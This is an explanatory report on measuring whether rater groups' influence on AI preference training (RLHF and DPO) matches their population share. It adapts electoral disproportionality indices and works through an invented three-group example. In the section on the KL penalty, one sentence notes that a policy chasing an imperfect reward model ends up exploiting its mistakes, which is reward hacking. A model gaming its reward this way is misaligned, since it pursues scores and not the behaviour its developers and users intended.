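# Measuring how far rater groups' influence on AI preference training departs from their share of the population

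## How raters' preferences train a model, and what a group's share of influence means

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. It can then continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably answer questions helpfully or decline dangerous requests. Developers train it to do these things afterwards, and one of their main methods is preference training. People called raters, who together make up the rater pool, read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer adjusts the model until it gives more answers of the kind they picked. The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

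The pool of raters seldom matches the people the model will serve. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) describe the typical pool as a convenience sample (roughly, whoever was easy to recruit) and warn that training on it can overweight some groups' judgements and underweight others'. The size of this distortion depends on how training turns raters' choices into model behaviour.

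### From a comparison to a trained model

Large developers mostly buy their comparisons from data vendors, who hire and manage the raters. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a typical contract. The buyer and vendor agree on detailed written instructions, the vendor delivers judgements in weekly batches over about six weeks, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the late ones. A rater sees a prompt with two or more answers and marks which is better, often on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Most training uses only which answer the rater preferred and ignores how strongly they preferred it. In this report, a comparison therefore means a single judgement that one answer to a prompt is better than another.

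AI judges now produce many of the popular preference datasets, although Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Preference training is also only one stage among several, which include reinforcement learning on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. A group's share of influence through its comparisons therefore applies to only one part of the training, possibly a modest one.

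*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks RLHF into four steps. First, raters rank answers. Second, the designers combine the rankings wherever several raters judged the same answer. Third, they use the result to build a reward model, which can score any answer. Fourth, they train the main model to produce answers that score higher. The designers make choices at each step, including who qualifies as a rater, whether to drop raters who give too many unexpected responses, and whether to preserve disagreement or average it out.

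In practice, each prompt often has only one rater, so there are no ratings to combine at that stage. This was true of HH and PRISM, two of the three public datasets tabulated in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). In these datasets, conflicting preferences from different raters are combined only when the reward model is trained on them.

The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. To fit it, developers assume that raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The chance that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

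$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Fitting means choosing the scores that make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

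over all comparisons, where $y^+$ is the answer the rater chose and $y^-$ the one the rater rejected. If the reward model already puts the chosen answer one point ahead, the comparison adds 0.31 to the sum. If it puts the chosen answer one point behind, the comparison adds 1.31 and pulls on the score difference about 2.7 times as hard. A comparison that contradicts the current scores therefore moves them further than one that confirms them. The rater's identity appears nowhere in the formula, so a group enters the fit only through its comparisons.

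Next comes the main model, or policy, which is best thought of as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over answers to each prompt. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer shifts the policy towards the answers that scored well. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model of 2022 whose recipe others copied, used about 33,000 prompts for its reward model and 31,000 for this stage. The objective is

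$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the starting version, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages, over the new policy's own answers, the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become. Developers add the penalty because the reward model is only a proxy, and a policy that chases its scores without restraint ends up exploiting its mistakes. The number β, the KL strength, sets how much the penalty counts. This problem has an exact solution:

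$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Each answer's starting probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. When β is small, the policy can put almost all the probability on the top-scoring answer, so a minority that prefers another answer may rarely get it.

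Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, uses that solution to skip the reward model. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels as soon as one subtracts the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Substituting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula leaves a loss that contains only the policy's own probabilities:

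$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

The developer minimizes this loss directly on the comparisons. According to Lambert, several studies found that reinforcement learning performs slightly better than DPO, but DPO remains widely used because it is simpler. A rater's comparisons influence the policy directly under DPO, whereas under RLHF they shape a reward model, which then scores thousands of answers that no rater saw.

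### Votes, seats and what a group receives

Political scientists have long measured disproportionality in elections, which Trinity College Dublin's *Least squares index* defines as the disparity between the distribution of votes and the allocation of seats. In the 2026 Scottish Parliament elections, for example, the Scottish National Party won 44.6% of the seats with 27.2% of the list vote (Hanretty, 2026, *The measurement of disproportionality in mixed member systems*). *Who does disproportionality favour?* (Hanretty and McMenamin, 2026) extends the idea beyond parties and parliaments. It treats disproportionality as a gap between an actor's share of outcomes and its share of inputs, and applies one measure to four domains of politics.

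The comparison between votes and seats also applies to preference training. The target population is the people whose views the training ought to represent, such as a country's adults or the model's users. A group's population share is its fraction of the target population, and it corresponds to a party's share of the votes. The group's share of influence on the training corresponds to the party's share of the seats. A disproportionality index is a formula that combines the gaps between these two shares, across all groups, into one number.

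The share of influence a group "receives" is hard to define because training produces no official count, like the count of seats after an election, and influence could be measured in at least four places.

The easiest measure of a group's influence to obtain is its pool share, the group's fraction of the raters. The next is its data share, the group's fraction of the total weight of comparisons in the training loss. An invented example, used throughout, shows how the two differ. Groups A, B and C make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the target population. A company recruits 100 raters, who complete unequal amounts of work.

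| Group | Population share | Raters | Pool share | Comparisons per rater | Comparisons | Data share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 70 | 70% | 110 | 7,700 | 77% |
| B | 30% | 25 | 25% | 80 | 2,000 | 20% |
| C | 10% | 5 | 5% | 60 | 300 | 3% |

Recruitment accounts for most of C's shortfall and workload for the rest. The example is small, but real datasets can also have few raters. According to Zhang and colleagues, HH holds 169,352 comparisons from only 115 raters, an average of nearly 1,500 each. PRISM has 1,500 raters with a median of 19 comparisons, and Zhang and colleagues' own dataset, Community Alignment, has 3,603 raters with a median of 67. Researchers have also had to deal with unequal workloads in practice. *Whose Preferences?* (2024), a study of how people's fairness judgements feed into AI, built on labels from an earlier task that had not asked every rater for the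 same number. Its authors collected new labels partly to control for each rater's influence.

Data share is defined by weight because a raw count of comparisons can mislead. InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine answers per prompt. Four answers yield six pairs and nine yield 36, so a rater who drew the longer lists would have produced up to six times as many comparisons per prompt. OpenAI averaged the loss within each prompt to stop the long lists from dominating. Sana and colleagues go further and divide each rater's loss by that rater's number of comparisons, a rule they call "one person, one voice". Under that rule alone, the data shares in the example would equal the pool shares of 70, 25 and 5%. The figures of 77, 20 and 3% assume that every comparison has the same weight, as in ordinary DPO.

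A group's outcome share is the fraction of the model's answers that match what the group prefers, on prompts where the groups prefer different answers. It measures how the model ends up behaving, which headcounts and weights do not, and it can differ greatly from the data share. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider two groups with opposite preferences and almost equal numbers. RLHF without the KL penalty gives the slightly larger group's answer every time, so a 51 to 49 split would produce outcome shares of 100% and 0%.

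The restriction to prompts where groups differ matters because a group can agree with an outcome it did not influence. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that rank items by a weighted score. For each group, it takes the fraction of all item pairs on which the collective ranking agrees with the group's own, divides it by the group's population share, and asks that the result be at least 1. On three real datasets, where people's preferences were fairly similar, every rule tested passed easily. This is to be expected, since a tenth of the population that shares the majority's view on nine pairs in ten scores 9 on this ratio, even if its preferences were never used.

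Outcome share can overstate a group's influence, because the group may get its way only because a larger group wanted the same thing or the starting model already behaved that way. The causal influence share avoids this problem by measuring the fraction of the model's change in training that is due to the group's comparisons. In principle, one could measure C's share by training the model with and without its 300 comparisons and comparing the results. Of the four measures, this one is the closest to the ordinary meaning of influence and the hardest to obtain. The example doesn't determine any group's outcome share or causal influence share, because both depend on what the groups prefer and on how the developer trains the model.

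### Where the analogy strains

Each seat in a parliament belongs to one party, so the parties' shares of seats sum to 100%. Pool shares and data shares also sum to 100%, but outcome shares don't have to. If groups A and B prefer the same answer, a model that gives it satisfies both, and if the model gives an answer nobody wanted, it satisfies no one. Causal influence is even harder to divide into shares. Two groups that pull equally hard in opposite directions can leave the model where it started, so there is no change to divide between them, even though each had an effect. An index designed for seats can still be calculated from outcome or influence figures, but the result means less than it would for a parliament.

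The analyst also chooses the groups, whereas in an election parties put themselves on the ballot and voters sort themselves among them. Sana and colleagues describe their raters by ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, and each rater belongs to a group in all seven categories. The same hundred people could be well balanced by gender and badly skewed by religion, so a disproportionality figure for a rater pool applies only to the grouping used to calculate it.

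A group's influence also depends on the answers its raters can choose from, which a language model usually writes. Zhang and colleagues imagine a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would want consolation that draws on their faith, others a secular reply. If the model offers only secular replies, a religious rater still picks one, and that comparison counts in full towards the group's data share even though it does not record what the rater wanted. The team surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, sampled answers from 21 models to the same everyday prompts, and found that such gaps were common. In 60 to 80% of cases, a set of four sampled answers contained none that leaned towards traditional values, or none that leaned towards "survival" values, meaning economic and physical security. Asking one model to write four answers with diverse values at once raised the average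 coverage of traditional values from 15 to 60%, and of survival values from 30 to 53%. An analyst cannot detect these missing preferences from any of the four shares without separately finding out what people would have chosen from a wider range of answers.

These strains may partly explain why the two literatures have stayed separate. A search of the preprint server arXiv found no published work that applies the electoral indices to preference training, so the adaptation and the figures worked from the A, B, C example are new here, and nobody has tried them on a real training run. Kim and colleagues use a related measure, dividing the probability that the policy gives a group's favourite answer by the group's population share. This is an advantage ratio, the share received divided by the population share, measured at the outcome stage. Baharav and colleagues use a ratio of the same form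 for agreement and report the worst-off group's value. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) has language models emulate how survey respondents voted, and its main measure is the largest gap, across groups, between a group's emulated and reported vote shares. That gap measures how accurately a model imitates each group, not how much influence the group had in training it.

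## Indices that add up absolute gaps

In the running example, group A's data share exceeds its population share by 17 percentage points, while B's falls short by 10 points and C's by 7. These surpluses and shortfalls always sum to zero, so to build a disproportionality index, political scientists either ignore the signs or square the gaps before adding them.

Write $p_i$ for the population share of group $i$, $s_i$ for the share it receives at some stage of training, and $n$ for the number of groups. Three well-known indices are then

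$$\text{Loosemore–Hanby} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |s_i - p_i|, \qquad \text{Rae} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |s_i - p_i|, \qquad \text{Gallagher} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\sum_i (s_i - p_i)^2}.$$

Rae's index, the oldest, is the average gap per party. John Loosemore and Victor Hanby introduced their index to the study of elections in 1971. Gallagher (1991) proposed the third, the "least squares index", in *Proportionality, Disproportionality and Electoral Systems*, and it is now the most common of the three. With shares in per cent, the example gives the following values.

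| | Population share | Gap in pool share | Gap in data share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 | +10 | +17 |
| Group B | 30 | −5 | −10 |
| Group C | 10 | −5 | −7 |
| **Loosemore–Hanby** | | **10** | **17** |
| **Rae** | | **6.67** | **11.33** |
| **Gallagher** | | **8.66** | **14.80** |

The Loosemore–Hanby index is the easiest to interpret. It halves the sum of absolute gaps because each point of excess weight in one group is also a point missing from another, so the sum counts it twice. A value of 17 means that 17% of the training weight would have to move between groups to make the data proportional. With 10,000 equally weighted comparisons, this would mean replacing 1,700 of A's with 1,000 more from B and 700 more from C. Renwick's *Was the 2015 election the most disproportional ever?* interprets that year's British result in the same way, with a value of 24 meaning that the over-represented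 parties held about 156 more seats than their votes justified. The index runs from 0, when every group receives exactly its population share, to 100, when all the weight belongs to people outside the target population.

Gallagher's index can't be read that way, since 14.80 isn't a percentage of anything in particular. In 2016, Canada's minister of democratic institutions held up a printout of the index's formula in the House of Commons. According to Trinity College Dublin, she was complaining that a committee had supplied the index instead of recommending a specific electoral system.

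Past elections give a sense of scale. In Gallagher's country averages for the elections of 1979 to 1989, West Germany scored 1.0 on his index and 1.4 on Loosemore–Hanby, the United Kingdom 16.6 and 20.0, and New Zealand, which then also elected each member from a single-member district, 14.0 and 17.1. The example's data shares are about as disproportional as New Zealand's parliaments were. *Measuring proportionality*, an essay from a newsletter on electoral systems, gives about 5 or below as the rule of thumb for calling a result proportional on either index. The example's pool shares would fail that test even before unequal workloads widen the gaps. However, the threshold comes from parliaments, and there is no established equivalent for raters.

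None of the three formulas shows which groups gain. If A had 43% of the data, B 40% and C 17%, the gaps would be −17, +10 and +7, and every index would have the same value as before, even though the small groups would now have the surplus. Hanretty and McMenamin developed a signed measure for this reason, and found that disproportionality favours small actors in only about 4% of elections. Readers can therefore usually guess the direction for a parliament, but it is harder to guess for a rater pool, because a company may deliberately recruit extra raters from small groups. An index value for training data therefore needs to be reported with the signed gaps.

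### Few large gaps or many small ones

Gallagher's case for squaring rests on two imaginary elections. In the first there are two parties. One wins 60% of the votes and 64% of the seats, and the other wins 40% and 36%. In the second there are eight parties. Four of them each win 15% of the votes and 16% of the seats, and the other four each win 10% and 9%. The Loosemore–Hanby index is 4 in both elections, because 4% of the seats are out of place in each. Gallagher thought it reasonable to call the first result less proportional, since both its parties are 4 points off and no party in the second is more than 1 point off. Squaring captures the difference:

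$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(4^2 + 4^2)} = 4, \qquad \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(8 \times 1^2)} = 2.$$

Rae's index also separates the two elections, with values of 4 and 1, but Gallagher considered that an over-correction. Because the index divides by the number of parties, many small parties can bring the average down even when the larger ones have large gaps. Rae left out parties below 0.5% of the vote, which doesn't help when many parties are just above that threshold. In Gallagher's data, Israel, with 13 to 15 parties, ranked as the fourth most proportional country on Rae's index but only near the middle on Loosemore–Hanby. Austria, with three to six parties and very small total gaps, dropped to eighth on Rae's index. Gallagher still credited Rae with recognizing that the total alone doesn't show whether it comes from a few large gaps or many small ones, and called his own index a "happy medium". When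 all gaps are the same size, his index is the geometric mean of the other two, so in the eight-party case it is $\sqrt{4 \times 1} = 2$.

Now suppose the parties are groups of raters. In the two-group version, a group with 60% of the population has 64% of the training weight, and a group with 40% has 36%. Splitting each group into quarters could give an eight-group version, in which four groups with 15% of the population have 16% of the weight each, and four groups with 10% have 9% each. In both versions, 60% of the population belong to groups with about 7% more weight than is proportional, and the other 40% belong to groups with 10% less. Yet Gallagher's index is half as large in the eight-group version.

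The lower figure makes sense in a parliament because a party usually votes as a bloc. Four extra points may give one party a majority, whereas one extra point for each of four rivals probably changes little. *Measuring proportionality* defends the focus on large absolute gaps for this reason, and Renwick likewise thinks that the Gallagher and Loosemore–Hanby indices capture effects on government better than they capture disproportionality itself.

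Rater groups don't vote as blocs, and whether their small surpluses add up depends on what they prefer. If the four over-represented groups all like the same kind of answer, the developer is in effect fitting the reward model to one group with 64% of the weight, and the value of 2 understates the problem. If their preferences are unrelated, one group's surplus will often offset another's, and 2 may be the better description. The shares alone don't show which case applies. This is a weakness of squaring when the groups are people, and a reason not to apply Gallagher's argument unchanged.

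A better argument for squaring the gaps is that it makes the index much less sensitive to chance when there are many groups. Suppose a company draws 100 raters at random from a population with two equal groups. It will rarely get exactly 50 from each, and the Loosemore–Hanby index for pool shares will average about 4. With twenty equal groups, the average rises to about 17, as high as for the skewed data shares in the example, even though the recruitment was unbiased. The Gallagher index, which squares the gaps, rises only from about 4 to about 7. So when a small pool is divided into many groups, much of a high Loosemore–Hanby value may be noise.

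Neither index accounts for the size of the pool. Bouyssou, Marchant and Pirlot make this point about parliaments in *A characterization of two disproportionality and malapportionment indices*. If two parties deserve half the seats each, a party with 4 of 6 seats has one too many, which hardly looks alarming, while a party with 400 of 600 has a hundred too many. An index built on shares gives both parliaments the same value. It also gives the same value whether a group has 4 of 6 raters or 400 of 600, so an analyst should report the number of raters alongside the index.

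The main result of Bouyssou and colleagues is that only the Loosemore–Hanby index, apart from a choice of scale, satisfies four conditions. The Gallagher index meets three of them and fails Substitution. Under Substitution, moving a seat between two parties that both have too many, or both have too few, leaves the index unchanged as long as both stay on the same side of their exact share. The reasoning is that no seat has passed from a party with too many to a party with too few, so nothing has improved. But Bouyssou and colleagues describe a case that makes the condition doubtful. Four parties deserve a quarter of the seats each. In one parliament they get 0, 20, 25 and 55 seats, and in another 0, 20, 40 and 40. One could argue that the second is better because it at least treats the last two parties alike, but Loosemore–Hanby is 30 for both. The Gallagher index falls from 27.8 in the first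 to 23.5 in the second.

Squaring can also produce an awkward result. Suppose the company in the example replaces 200 of B's comparisons with 200 from C, so that B's data share falls from 20% to 18% and C's rises from 3% to 5%. The Loosemore–Hanby index stays at 17. The Gallagher index rises from 14.80 to 15.13 because B's gap was already larger in points, even though C's data share had been less than a third of its population share. Anyone who considers this change an improvement is probably judging gaps relative to group size, which neither index does.

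In real elections, the choice between the two indices has mattered less than these examples suggest. Across the 82 elections that Gallagher examined, the two had a correlation of 0.98. In *Mapping the Indices of Seats–Votes Disproportionality and Inter-Election Volatility*, Taagepera and Grofman (2003) compared 19 indices on 12 criteria and preferred Gallagher's on balance, but described its advantages over Loosemore–Hanby as "not large" and "debatable". Nobody knows whether the correlation would be as high across rater pools, where the number of groups can range from two genders to dozens of nationalities.

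### The new-state paradox

The Loosemore–Hanby index is always lowest for the seat allocation that the largest-remainders method produces, and Gallagher also objected that it therefore inherits that method's paradoxes. Alexander Hamilton proposed the method in 1792 for dividing the US House of Representatives among the states. It divides the total vote by the number of seats to get a quota, gives each party a seat for every full quota, and gives any leftover seats to the parties with the most votes left over.

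In Gallagher's example, parties A and B compete for two seats. A has 68 votes and B has 22. A third party, C, then joins and wins 10 new votes.

| | A and B only | With C |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | 68, 22 | 68, 22, 10 |
| Quota | 90 / 2 = 45 | 100 / 2 = 50 |
| Seats for full quotas | A: 1 | A: 1 |
| Votes left over | A: 23, B: 22 | A: 18, B: 22, C: 10 |
| Last seat | A | B |
| Result | 2–0 | 1–1–0 |

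C wins no seats, and A and B have the same votes as before, yet a seat has moved from A to B. This is called the new-state paradox because the US version involves a state joining the Union. In both cases, the method's allocation has the lower Loosemore–Hanby index, so it looks more proportional. Without C, the index is 24.4 if A gets both seats and 25.6 if A and B get one each. With C, it is 32 if A gets both and 28 if A and B get one each.

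Gallagher's own index reverses as well. In the three-party case, it is 28.4 for giving both seats to A and 24.6 for an even split. *The Census and the Second Law*, a 2017 study of apportionment, notes that Hamilton's method minimizes any measure that adds up the gaps raised to a fixed power of one or more, which includes the squared gaps in Gallagher's index.

A company might be choosing between two datasets of the same size for a model that will serve groups A and B in the ratio 68 to 22. In the first dataset, all the ratings come from A. In the second, half come from A and half from B. Both indices are lower for the first. The company then decides that the model will also serve group C, which will make up a tenth of the users and has contributed to neither dataset. Both indices are now lower for the second, although neither the data nor the ratio of A to B has changed.

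Niemeyer and Niemeyer (2015), in *Apportionment Methods*, reply that this is no paradox, because a newcomer changes everyone's exact entitlement. A's falls from 1.51 seats to 1.36, and B's from 0.49 to 0.44. A's entitlement falls more in absolute terms, so it isn't strange that A gives up a seat. The reply also works for the two datasets. Counting C lowers A's population share from 76% to 68%, so a dataset made up only of A's comparisons is further from proportional than before.

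Changing the method of allocation would not remove all such difficulties. *Quota and population monotonicity across house sizes are incompatible for apportionment*, a 2026 paper, shows that even with four states, no method can always round each state's entitlement to a neighbouring whole number and also respond consistently to changes in population and house size. The difficulty arises because seats are indivisible. Training data can be weighted more finely, since a developer can multiply the loss on a comparison by any positive number, and so can make data shares exactly proportional as long as every group has supplied some comparisons. The paradox remains relevant for ranking datasets as they stand and for choosing small panels, where each group must have a whole number of members, but it seems a weak reason to reject either index for training data in general.

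### The ceiling on the Gallagher index

Researchers often describe the Gallagher index as running from 0 to 1, or to 100 when the shares are in per cent. *Disproportionality is Sensitive to the Number of Parties*, a preprint of May 2026, proves that it can't reach 1 when several parties share the vote. The ceiling depends on the effective number of parties, a measure that Markku Laakso and Rein Taagepera introduced in 1979:

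$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

Four equal parties give $N = 4$. If the parties are unequal, $N$ is smaller than the actual count, because large parties dominate the sum. In *What can the Effective Number of Parties tell us*, Worth (2026) explains that a value of 2.70 for Canada's 2025 election means the vote was as fragmented as if 2.70 equal parties had shared it. For groups A, B and C, the sum of squares is $0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46$, so there are effectively 2.17 groups.

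One can derive the ceiling by multiplying out the squares in the Gallagher formula, with shares now as fractions of 1:

$$G^2 = \frac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_i p_i^2 + \sum_i s_i^2 - 2\sum_i p_i s_i\Big) \le \frac{1}{2}\Big(\frac{1}{N} + 1\Big), \qquad\text{so}\qquad G \le \sqrt{\frac{N+1}{2N}}.$$

The first sum is $1/N$ by definition. The second is at most 1, which it reaches when one group receives everything. The third can't be negative, so the bracket is largest when that sum is zero. This requires the group receiving everything to have no population share. In the example, the ceiling is $\sqrt{0.73}$, or about 0.85.

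A company could reach this ceiling by hiring all its raters from a single group outside the target population, say in a country the model will not serve. Loosemore–Hanby would then be 100, but Gallagher's index would reach only 85. If all the raters come from the target population, the worst case in the example is that group C supplies every comparison, which gives 90 on Loosemore–Hanby and 79 on Gallagher's index.

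An earlier version of the preprint, *Disproportionality at Fair Elections Cannot Exceed 1/sqrt(2)* (2025), had a lower ceiling of $\sqrt{(N-1)/(2N)}$, where $N$ is the number of parties. It assumed a fair election, in which no party wins more seats than a party with more votes. The worst fair result is one where all parties tie in votes and one takes every seat, which gives 0.5 for two parties and approaches 0.71 as the number of parties grows. The lower ceiling can help find data errors. *An Upper Bound on the District-Level Disproportionality*, a research note of September 2025, reports 31 districts in an election archive with values above 0.71, which turned out to be errors that credited seats to the wrong party. The higher ceiling is the safe one for raters, because recruitment isn't guaranteed to be fair in this sense and a small group can easily supply most of the comparisons.

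The May version also proposes a complementary index that runs from 0 to 1 however fragmented the vote is, to separate how disproportional a result was from how disproportional it could have been. One simple way to do this is to divide the Gallagher index by its ceiling. In the example, this raises the index from 8.66 to 10.1 for pool shares and from 14.80 to 17.3 for data shares. The February preprint called the ceiling a problem for comparisons between countries and over time, since votes have become more fragmented. The May version says only that researchers may sometimes want the adjustment.

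The milder position looks right, at least for raters. The ceiling is 0.87 for two equal groups and never drops below 0.71, so dividing by it can't change a comparison much. In Gallagher's two-party and eight-party cases, the adjusted values are 4.6 and 2.7 instead of 4 and 2. Most of the difference between the two cases remains because it comes from squaring the gaps, not from the ceiling. *Measuring disproportionality, volatility and malapportionment* (Koppel and Diskin, 2009) had already modified the Gallagher index for another reason, to satisfy a formal list of desirable properties. The modified index always ranks results in the same order as a measure based on the cosine of the angle between the two sets of shares.

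Calculating $N$ requires a figure for every group, but published statistics often lump the smallest groups together as "other". Electoral researchers have the same problem with incomplete returns, which *Does the measure of party system size matter with incomplete election returns?* (2026) investigates using district results from Ireland. Lumping groups together usually has a tiny effect on the ceiling. If C were really ten groups of 1% each, $N$ would rise from 2.17 to 2.22 and the ceiling would still be 0.85. Adjusting for the ceiling makes no difference to comparisons between stages of the same training run. Pool shares and data shares are compared with the same population shares, so they have the same ceiling, and the Gallagher index rises by 71% from one to the other with or without the adjustment. The adjustment could matter when an analyst compares different groupings of the same pool.

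## Indices that compare ratios, and how to choose among them

When the company in the example replaced 200 of B's comparisons with 200 from C, the Gallagher index rose, even though C had been getting less than a third of its proportional share. To register that swap as an improvement, an index has to measure each gap against the size of the group. The Sainte-Laguë index does this. It goes back to a short article of 1910 by the French mathematician André Sainte-Laguë, and one can write it in two ways:

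$$\text{Sainte-Laguë} = \sum_i \frac{(s_i-p_i)^2}{p_i} = \sum_i p_i\left(\frac{s_i}{p_i}-1\right)^2.$$

The forms are equal because $s_i - p_i$ equals $p_i(s_i/p_i - 1)$. Squaring this gives a factor of $p_i^2$, and dividing by $p_i$ leaves a single $p_i$. The fraction $s_i/p_i$ is the group's advantage ratio. As Hanretty points out, the weighted average of these ratios is always 1, so any departure from 1 indicates disproportionality. The index is the population-weighted average of the squared departures. With shares in per cent, the example gives the following values.

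| Group | Population share | Pool-share ratio | Contribution | Data-share ratio | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 1.17 | 1.67 | 1.28 | 4.82 |
| B | 30 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 3.33 |
| C | 10 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.30 | 4.90 |
| **Sainte-Laguë** | | | **5.00** | | **13.05** |

C makes up a tenth of the population but contributes half of the total for pool shares. After the swap of 200 comparisons, the index for data shares falls from 13.05 to 12.12.

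These numbers are easier to interpret after dividing by 100 and taking the square root. The result is the standard deviation of the advantage ratio across the target population, with each person assigned their group's ratio. The mean ratio is 1, and the standard deviation is 0.22 for pool shares and 0.36 for data shares.

The index also avoids the new-state paradox, because adding a group with no data can't change how it ranks datasets. When the ratio of group A's users to group B's is 68 to 22, the index is 32.4 for a dataset containing only A's comparisons and 35.4 for one split evenly between A and B. If group C is added with a tenth of the users and no data, the values rise to 47.1 and 50.4, but their order stays the same. With shares as fractions, the index equals $\sum_i s_i^2/p_i - 1$. Adding a group without data shrinks every other group's user share $p_i$ by the same factor, which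 multiplies the sum by the same amount for every dataset. Gallagher considered this a strong argument for making Sainte-Laguë the standard measure, but political scientists adopted the Gallagher index instead.

A drawback in the same figures is that leaving out B, about a quarter of the original population, produces a lower value than doubling its share. A group that receives nothing adds exactly its population share to the index, while the penalty for over-representation has no limit. A second measure is useful for anyone who considers exclusion the worst outcome for a group.

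### The largest and smallest ratios

The D'Hondt index is the largest advantage ratio of any group, $\max_i s_i/p_i$. A related index uses the smallest ratio, $\min_i s_i/p_i$. *Measuring proportionality* links the smallest ratio to the "Adams index" and to the philosopher John Rawls's idea of judging an arrangement by how the worst-off fare under it. In the example, group A has the largest ratio, at 1.17 for pool shares and 1.28 for data shares. Group C has the smallest, at 0.50 for pool shares and 0.30 for data shares.

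For training data, the largest and smallest ratios have a practical meaning that they lack in a parliament. The largest is the factor by which the dataset must grow to become exactly proportional if the company keeps all its data, and the smallest is the fraction the company can keep if it only discards data. In the first case, A's 7,700 comparisons must be 60% of the total, so the dataset has to grow from 10,000 comparisons to about 12,830, or 1.28 times its size. In the second, C's 300 comparisons must be 10% of what remains, so the company can keep 3,000 comparisons, or 0.30 of what it had.

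Neither ratio summarizes all the groups well. At Italy's 1983 election, the Val d'Aosta Union won 0.159% of the seats with 0.076% of the votes. On the D'Hondt index, its ratio of about 2.1 made this the most disproportional of the 82 elections Gallagher examined, although Italy did well on every other index. He tried ignoring parties below 5% of the vote, but Austria's results then depended on a party that had won 4.98%. With 0.02 percentage points more, that party would have counted, and Austria would have dropped from among the most proportional countries to eleventh. Small rater pools can cause the same problem. In a pool of 100, one rater from a group with 0.5% of the population gives that group a ratio of 2.

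The D'Hondt index has its odd form because it is tied to a method for allocating seats. Gallagher argues that every such method implies its own definition of disproportionality, and that many indices favor a particular method. In his example, three parties with 60, 28 and 12% of the votes compete for five seats. The D'Hondt method divides each party's votes by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives the seats to the five highest results. The Sainte-Laguë method divides by 1, 3, 5 and so on, which makes further seats harder for a large party to win. A modified version raises the first divisor to 1.4 to make a first seat harder to win. The table applies the results to a panel of five raters.

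| Panel | Method | Loosemore–Hanby | Gallagher | Sainte-Laguë | Largest ratio | Smallest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–1–0 | D'Hondt | 20 | 17.4 | 21.0 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 3–2–0 | Modified Sainte-Laguë | 12 | 12 | 17.1 | 1.43 | 0 |
| 3–1–1 | Sainte-Laguë, largest remainders | 8 | 8 | 7.6 | 1.67 | 0.71 |

Only the largest ratio favours the panel with four raters from the biggest group and none from the smallest. With one rater in five, the smallest group would have 1.67 times its proportional share, the kind of excess the D'Hondt method is designed to prevent. Preventing that excess seems the wrong priority for a rater panel, where a missing group has no say at all.

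A company that fills its panel by one method and then reports the matching index is bound to score well. Gallagher called tests of this kind questionable but ultimately unavoidable. According to Kestelman in *Voting matters*, the political scientist Arend Lijphart rejected the implied relativism, arguing that largest remainders and Sainte-Laguë are inherently more proportional than D'Hondt. That would justify an index that favours them. The dispute matters for small panels, but much less for data shares, which weighting can make exactly proportional.

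### Unfairness to a group and effect on the whole

The British general election of 2015 shows how much the indices can differ. The Electoral Reform Society, a campaign group, used the Loosemore–Hanby index and called the election the most disproportional in the country's history. Renwick had used Gallagher's index and called it the least disproportional since 1992. When he compared the elections since 1945, 2015 was roughly tied with 1983 as the most disproportional on Loosemore–Hanby, eighth on Gallagher, and clearly the most disproportional on Sainte-Laguë.

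Renwick traces the difference to how the indices treat results like those of the Liberal Democrats in 2010 and the UK Independence Party (UKIP) in 2015. The Liberal Democrats won 23.0% of the votes and 8.8% of the seats, while UKIP won 12.6% of the votes and 0.15% of the seats. The Liberal Democrats had the larger gap, 14.3 percentage points against 12.5, so their result adds more to both absolute indices. But they still received 38% of their proportional share of seats, while UKIP received only about 1%, so UKIP's result adds more to the Sainte-Laguë index, about 12 points against about 9.

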